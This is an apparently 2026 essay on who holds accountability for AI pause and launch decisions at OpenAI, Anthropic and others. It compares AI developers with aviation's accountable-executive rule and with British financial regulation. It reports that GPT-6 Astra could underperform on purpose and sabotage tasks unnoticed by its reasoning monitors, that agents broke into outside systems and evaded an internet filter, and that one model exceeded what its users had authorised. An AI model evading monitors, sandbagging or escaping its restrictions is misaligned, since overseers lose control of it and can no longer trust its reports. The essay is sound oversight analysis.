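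On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its *Preparedness Framework*. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause in all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Voluntarily" is accurate, since no American regulator had to approve the pause or could have ordered OpenAI to continue it.

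OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke to reporters about the new measures, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but he may not have been the one who decided. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or his designee.

It is also unclear whether the framework required the pause. Its commitment to halt development applies to Critical models. In August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and it continued smaller-scale training. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI ever considered Astra Critical and its safeguards inadequate at the same time.

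Not For Private Gain makes the stronger criticism that OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before building one, but had not done so. Its staff had to write the requirements while the model was on hold. The people who wanted to resume training may therefore have helped decide what counted as safe enough, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about the process to show whether they did.

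OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. Outsiders cannot observe a pause in training, so OpenAI is the only source for its length and cost. The company has a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice, but it also planned to sell shares to the public, which would have made a false statement about its main product risky.

In August, OpenAI gave people below the chief executive the power to pause an activity. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

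In June the staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason to let it continue. Airline captains have a similar power over a single departure. But the rule covers a particular piece of training or testing and doesn't allow these teams to block a launch.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the test in its framework. It began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, mentions the SAG, the chief executive or a designee.

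The SSC's powers suggest that it cleared Astra as well, and it would be strange to skip a final review for the first Critical model. But neither document mentions the committee, and its members may have attached conditions that the public doesn't know about.

OpenAI published far more about the risks it accepted than about who accepted them. The evidence in Astra's favour included these comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol:

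| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The main evidence against launching Astra concerned OpenAI's ability to monitor it. OpenAI checks the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI launched it anyway because these results came mostly from tests in which the model had been told to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke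 safety restrictions less often overall.

That argument is reasonable, but it is the kind of judgement about residual risk that an accountable executive has to answer for. The monitors were supposed to catch any misbehaviour that the model's training had failed to prevent, and the launch meant accepting that the monitors had become less reliable.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and it clarified how the test based on the Hugging Face attack related to the model's training. An approver who read only the original version would have seen a somewhat more confident case.

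The known effects of caution were that parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by several weeks and the launch was narrower. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the launch with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Outsiders can verify these restrictions more easily than a pause in training because they can use the product.

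### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused again within three weeks of the launch. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a question to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused the rest of the training and testing of its most capable models, along with other uses in which the models could operate tools.

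The Associated Press (2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer. Both explanations may be right, because a new escape would look worse after several earlier ones. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it didn't say who had to be confident.

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra's ability to stay within such limits.

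Of the 2026 decisions, this one looks most like an airline cancelling a flight after an inspection, because evaluators found a fault and the company gave up a scheduled launch. The press reports don't establish who insisted on this. The SAG may have recommended against the launch, the SSC may have refused its approval, or Altman may have seen the results and no longer wanted to defend them.

During its September pause, OpenAI held back its newest models while preparing customers for more autonomous use of GPT-6 Astra, which it had already launched. On 29 September it extended Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. These decisions are consistent if Astra is safer than its successor, but OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it would have if it had also withdrawn Astra.

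### Anthropic's pauses

When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic at first said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that neither company was stopping its work altogether.

Less than two weeks later, on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had admitted in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The training pause may well have begun before the company's reassuring statement to Axios, in which case the public learned of it late.

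These measures concern training and testing, so they fall under the RSO's duty to approve relevant decisions about development. The RSO could have ordered them, or the engineers in charge of the tests could have stopped on their own. Apart from the weeks of lost training, the losses are unknown. Halting the evaluations also set back safety work, because a company learns less about its models' dangerous cyber skills when it isn't testing for them.

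The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November can at least be attributed to a named person, the chief executive, Dario Amodei. His authority is also clear, since a chief executive can always decline to sell a product. The company's old commitment to pause was no longer in force, so this pause was discretionary.

Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the announcement is some evidence against them. But they were writing about development as well as deployment. A company that stops general releases can keep training better models and using them internally, which may be where the greatest risk lies. It can also give selected customers access to them.

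### Eleven decisions

| Case | Who decided, as far as is known | Written power | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, 2023–24 | OpenAI's leaders reportedly refused the team's requests | A public promise with no timetable | Little, if the reports are right | The promise, but not the amounts |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft | None known, as the joint board had to review first | None known | Sworn testimony and Microsoft's later confirmation |
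| Two delayed OpenAI models | The SSC asked and the company complied | The SSC's power over launches | Unknown | Kolter's testimony |
| Reorganisation of Preparedness, July 2026 | Not named | Ordinary management authority | Unknown | OpenAI's statement on who reports to whom |
| Transfer of about 150 Anthropic engineers, August 2026 | Not named | Ordinary management authority | Lost product work | Very little |
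| OpenAI's August pause | Not named | *Preparedness Framework*, at least in part | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's announcements |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations and paused training environments | Not named | Possibly the RSO's approval duty | Several weeks of some training | Anthropic's own post |
| Launch of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not named, though the framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee | *Preparedness Framework* and the SSC's approval right | Several weeks' delay and a narrower launch | The restrictions and the published test results |
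| OpenAI's September pause | Not named | Not stated | Unknown | OpenAI's report and press coverage |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not named | Not stated | A planned launch | That the model did not appear |
| Anthropic's November pause in releases | The chief executive announced it | His general authority, and a policy that permits pauses | Delayed sales | Whether new models go on general release |

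The table makes the companies look more cautious than a complete list would. A company has good reason to announce a pause, because the announcement reassures customers and governments, but no reason to disclose that a safety officer objected to a launch and was overruled. Microsoft admitted what happened in India only after a magazine investigated it, and the advice of 27 June became public because the evaluation ended in an attack on another company. Many other objections may have been overruled before launches that turned out well, and nobody would have looked for them.

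When Amodei, as chief executive, pauses releases, this doesn't show whether the RSO could have imposed the same pause. Evidence of that would require a case in which the RSO refused a release that Amodei wanted, and no such case is public. Similarly, outsiders could not tell whether Altman always followed the SAG's advice or ignored it.

Kolter's two requests come closest to the necessary test, but it isn't known how much the managers wanted to launch on time. He also didn't say how many launches the committee had reviewed. Two delays would suggest a more active committee if it had reviewed five launches than if it had reviewed fifty.

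The missing information probably exists, at least at OpenAI, which promises to keep a record of the SAG's decisions. If the company published each recommendation with the final decision, even a year later and without technical details, outsiders could count how often the chief executive had overruled his advisers.

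## The case for and against one accountable executive at an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely named the person who decided on their pauses and launches in 2026. A law could change that by copying the aviation rule. Each developer would have to name one executive with the final say over training, internal use and launches, control of the money, staff and computing power, and ultimate responsibility for safety. The argument for such a law has four premises:

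1. When several people share responsibility for a decision, nobody answers for the whole of it.
2. Someone who controls both the money and the operations can't plead that they lacked the means to act.
3. People decide more carefully if they expect to face the consequences personally.
4. AI developers resemble airlines closely enough for the rule to work for them too.

The comparison with airlines is the only premise specific to AI. The others are about organisations in general, so evidence from other industries is relevant to them.

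### Shared responsibility and control of the means

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that when two teams share a risk, each may assume the other is dealing with it. He advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk among several executives because this can dilute it. He concedes that no public data show how often risks fall between teams at AI companies. The Nimrod's safety case, which three organisations shared, is a better-documented example.

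Shared responsibility can still be clear. If two people must approve a launch, each knows what to do and either can stop it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may work this way. When the harm is irreversible, the extra check matters more than knowing whom to blame.

The premise therefore supports the view that one executive should answer for every decision to go ahead, but not that the executive should have sole control, since other people should keep the power to stop. In aviation, some people below the accountable executive have this power. A captain, for example, can delay a flight. But nobody in the company has a formal veto over the executive. An AI developer that added such a veto would depart from the aviation rule, probably for the better.

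The premise about means is true almost by definition. An executive who controlled the chips could not say that other people had refused to provide them, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team could.

That executive could still offer the excuse that nobody knew how to make the model safe. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that sufficiently dangerous models will probably need methods for showing affirmatively that they are safe, and that these methods don't exist yet. Spending more money can't produce them in time for a launch. But an executive with the final say can always hold the model back, so not knowing how to make it safe doesn't excuse launching it. This is a good reason to give the same person control of resources and the final say.

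### Ten years of personal accountability in British finance

It is hard to test whether the prospect of personal consequences changes decisions, because a decision that fear has improved looks like any other good decision. The most relevant evidence comes from the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes its main parts:

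- A regulator must approve senior managers as fit and proper before a firm appoints them.
- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which shows who answers for what.
- The firm itself must certify, every year, less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers.
- Staff must follow conduct rules, and the firm has to train them and report breaches.

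The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Unlike the aviation rule, the regime names many people and divides the firm's responsibilities among them, so it is evidence about personal accountability but not about making one executive accountable for everything.

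The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, though they were answering their own regulator. However, the Treasury concluded in April 2026 that several of the legal requirements brought no additional improvement in governance or conduct. Some firms had to carry out thousands of individual assessments for the annual certificates, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The Treasury received 58 responses, many of them from firms and trade associations that would save money under lighter rules. Neither review shows whether financial firms now take fewer dangerous risks.

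The regulators have penalised few senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank's supplier was ready to run its new computer system. The move to that system in 2018 had left many customers unable to use their accounts.

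The TSB case is close to what an AI accountable executive might face, because the company went ahead without enough evidence that its system was ready. But the manager was fined only five years later, and the bank's own fine of £48.65 million was nearly 600 times as large. A similar penalty might not deter other managers much. They may well worry more about being investigated, or about a regulator refusing to approve them for their next job. Outsiders also can't tell whether penalties are rare because managers behave well or because regulators seldom catch those who don't.

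The government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The regulators finalised a first set of changes in April 2026. Most took effect on 24 April and the rest in July and September (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The larger changes need legislation (HFW, *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, 2026). The Treasury plans to take the certification of junior staff out of the statute and leave any replacement to the regulators. Firms could also fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, although the wait is already fairly short. In the most recent quarter reported, the FCA (2026) decided 94.7% of applications within two months.

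A minority of respondents objected that without prior approval, firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their group's headquarters. An AI developer could similarly pick an executive who rarely says no.

The reforms keep the central principle that named senior managers answer for the main risks. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widespread wish to simplify the regime "without undermining its benefits". After ten years, then, accountability at the top has far more support than the paperwork for junior staff. This moderately supports the premise and suggests that an AI rule should name very few people.

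### How far AI developers resemble airlines

Airlines and AI developers are most comparable as organisations. Both have managers under commercial pressure and specialists who find problems but don't control the budget. Their risks are less comparable. Schuett warns that findings from other industries may not apply to AI companies, because AI companies concentrate on research and their technology has so many uses.

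Aviation also has much clearer standards for what is safe enough. The FAA wants failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit. They think regulators should set one and developers should publish their own in the meantime. An example would be a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. But they admit that nobody can yet show rigorously that a given set of safeguards keeps the risk below such a limit.

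Critics can therefore object that it is unfair or pointless to make someone answer for a risk that nobody can measure. The British standard of reasonable steps is a good reply, because an investigator can establish whether an executive waited for the test results, paid for a second test when the first was unclear, and read the safety staff's objections without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

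The objection still has some force, because airlines get frequent feedback from small incidents, whereas a careless AI executive might release several dangerous models without visible harm and look as competent as a careful one. Executives are less deterred by personal consequences that only a rare disaster would trigger.

The danger can also begin earlier in AI than in aviation. An aircraft's safety risks begin when it starts flying, but Campos and colleagues note that people could lose control of an AI model while it is still in training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any launch. An accountable executive whose authority covered only launches would have had no authority to stop that evaluation. AI developers can adopt the aviation rule, but only if the executive's authority also covers training, testing and internal use.

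### The chief executive's interest in launching

The person with enough authority to serve as the accountable executive is usually the chief executive, who also has the strongest commercial interest in launching. At OpenAI, the aviation rule might only confirm the present arrangement, in which the chief executive may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, instead recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group.

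An executive with no stake in the launch would probably have no budget for repairing the model. Making the Safety Advisory Group's advice binding has a different weakness, because the chief executive or a designee appoints its members. It seems better to keep the chief executive accountable and give the veto to a body that the chief executive doesn't appoint. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes fairly close to this.

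A developer can also reduce the conflict of interest by making some decisions earlier. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk work before the final training run, including setting limits and working out which safeguards the model will need. There is less pressure from a release date then. A chief executive who has already signed a limit will also find it harder to justify relaxing it later.

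Williams and Freund make two proposals that would also restrict the chief executive's discretion. Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability, and it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. They think such commitments would cost relatively little and make the company meaningfully more accountable. Unlike the aviation rule, a staffing minimum would protect the safety budget whatever the executive in charge thought of it.

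### Scapegoats

Naming one executive also gives a company someone to blame. A board could give the title to a middle manager, let the chief executive push through launches, and dismiss the manager after an accident. At IndiGo, the regulator removed an official who ranked below the accountable manager. In the British consultation, some respondents warned that if regulators cut too many senior roles, they might leave gaps in accountability or put too much responsibility on the people who remained.

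The aviation definition rules out a manager who needs someone else's permission to spend money or cancel a launch. This offers the executive some protection, but only if an inspector checks that the executive has that authority. Good records would also help an executive prove that they asked for more testing and didn't get it.

A less obvious danger of personal blame is that an executive who must answer for every known risk has a reason to avoid hearing about some of them. Campos and colleagues point out that staff at each level already have incentives to report good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know about risk. An airline's promise not to punish honest reports doesn't protect the executive, who may prefer to be able to say that nobody told him. A reasonable-steps standard should therefore also cover what the executive did to find out about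 risks.

### Copying the role without the rest of the system

The most serious objection is that AI developers hold no certificate for a regulator to suspend, so naming an accountable executive might change little. Supporters of the aviation model can accept this and reply that nobody should copy the role without also copying aviation's safety manager and regulator.

The British regime suggests a way to regulate the person more directly. A regulator could interview an AI developer's proposed accountable executive and refuse approval if someone else controlled the computing budget. The Treasury also plans to let regulators specify when they may approve senior managers for a limited time or with conditions, which would suit a role that nobody has tried in AI. But financial firms also need authorisation to do business, so the British system doesn't show that approving individuals works without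 licensing the company.

Even without a new regulator, naming one accountable executive would let directors, courts and journalists know whom to question. In California, if the developer's framework promised that this executive would approve every launch, the developer would also have to keep that promise, so the attorney general could ask who approved a particular model.

### The three lines model

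The main alternative to concentrating accountability is the three lines of defence model, which separates the people who take risks from those who challenge them and those who audit the whole process. It became popular in banking after the crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett adapts it to AI companies:

| Line | What it does | Who would do it at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Business owners | Build the products and manage the risks they create | Research and product managers, up to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer |
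| Risk and compliance staff | Advise the business owners, monitor them and challenge their decisions | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the risk management process |
| Internal audit | Checks independently whether the other two lines are doing their work well | An audit team that reports directly to the board |

The model's main advantage over the aviation rule is that its auditors report directly to the board. Part-time directors depend heavily on what executives tell them, and an auditor inside the company can tell them what the executives have left out. Outside auditors can help too, but Schuett thinks they may lack context, may not get access to sensitive research, and usually see the company only at one point in time. Illinois's SB 315 nonetheless requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year, according to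 the Future of Life Institute.

The model has well-known weaknesses. Business owners have often put profit before safety. Risk staff may lack the expertise to challenge them, or may see only what the business owners choose to show them. Auditors often arrive too late. Schuett also quotes the criticism that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", which could be used to argue for a single accountable executive.

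There is little evidence on whether the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisations used it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The evidence for the model is about as weak as the evidence for the accountable executive, so choosing between the two designs depends mostly on reasoning about incentives.

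Campos and colleagues propose a more detailed version of the same separation. Senior managers own particular risks and decide whether to go ahead, following rules the company has set in advance. A chief risk officer is accountable for the process and challenges the managers, but must not make the risk decisions, because an adviser who also decides has a conflict of interest. A board committee oversees the managers, and independent auditors test the system. They also propose a culture in which people speak up, and public disclosure.

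By this standard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer should not both look after the process and approve decisions. A veto makes an adviser harder to ignore, as a defender of Anthropic could reply, but somebody else then has to challenge the officer.

The two designs are easier to combine than their supporters imply. An AI developer could make its chief executive accountable for every decision to go ahead, have a chief risk officer challenge those decisions, and have internal audit report to a board committee that can stop a launch. This would answer the complaint that no one is really in charge and give safety staff a way to bypass the chief executive. In effect, it would add an accountable executive to the EU Code's division of responsibilities.

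### What independent ratings reward

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators in total. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

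Two of the areas concern how safety is organised. The table also includes the earlier governance grades from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Governance and accountability, 2025 | Governance and accountability, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C- | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C |
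| Meta | D- | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ | F | D- |
| xAI | C- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D+ | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The governance grades are limited evidence of who has authority over launches. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. A developer could therefore raise its grade considerably by improving its whistleblowing policy, without giving anyone more power to stop a launch. Small changes in the grades between years also mean little, because the experts choose their own weights and the panel's membership has changed.

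The institute considers who makes decisions as part of risk governance, which is one of four indicators under safety frameworks and has no separate grade. It divides risk governance into the same six parts as Campos and colleagues because their organisation, SaferAI, developed the indicators. The criteria favour companies that separate decisions, advice, audit and oversight, so a low grade can't show that concentrating authority in one executive is a mistake.

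In grading AI developers, the Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed Chinese commitments that call for each company to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security. This is closer to the aviation rule than anything in California's law, but none of the three has published a framework, so outsiders can't tell what authority such a leader would have.

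Meta now comes at least as close to the aviation rule as OpenAI does. Under the framework it published in April 2026, its Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation and mitigation process, and models need that officer's approval for deployment, so it is clear whom to question about a launch. The officer must also make sure that the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the work, has enough people, money and computing power.

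The panel gave Meta a C- for its framework, partly because the company doesn't disclose its thresholds and takes a narrow view of which risks count. Reviewers also noted that the framework doesn't state that the board has any power over deployment decisions, and it describes no audit. If the Chief AI Officer wants to launch a dangerous model, the person best placed to object is the director, who works under the officer and depends on the officer for resources.
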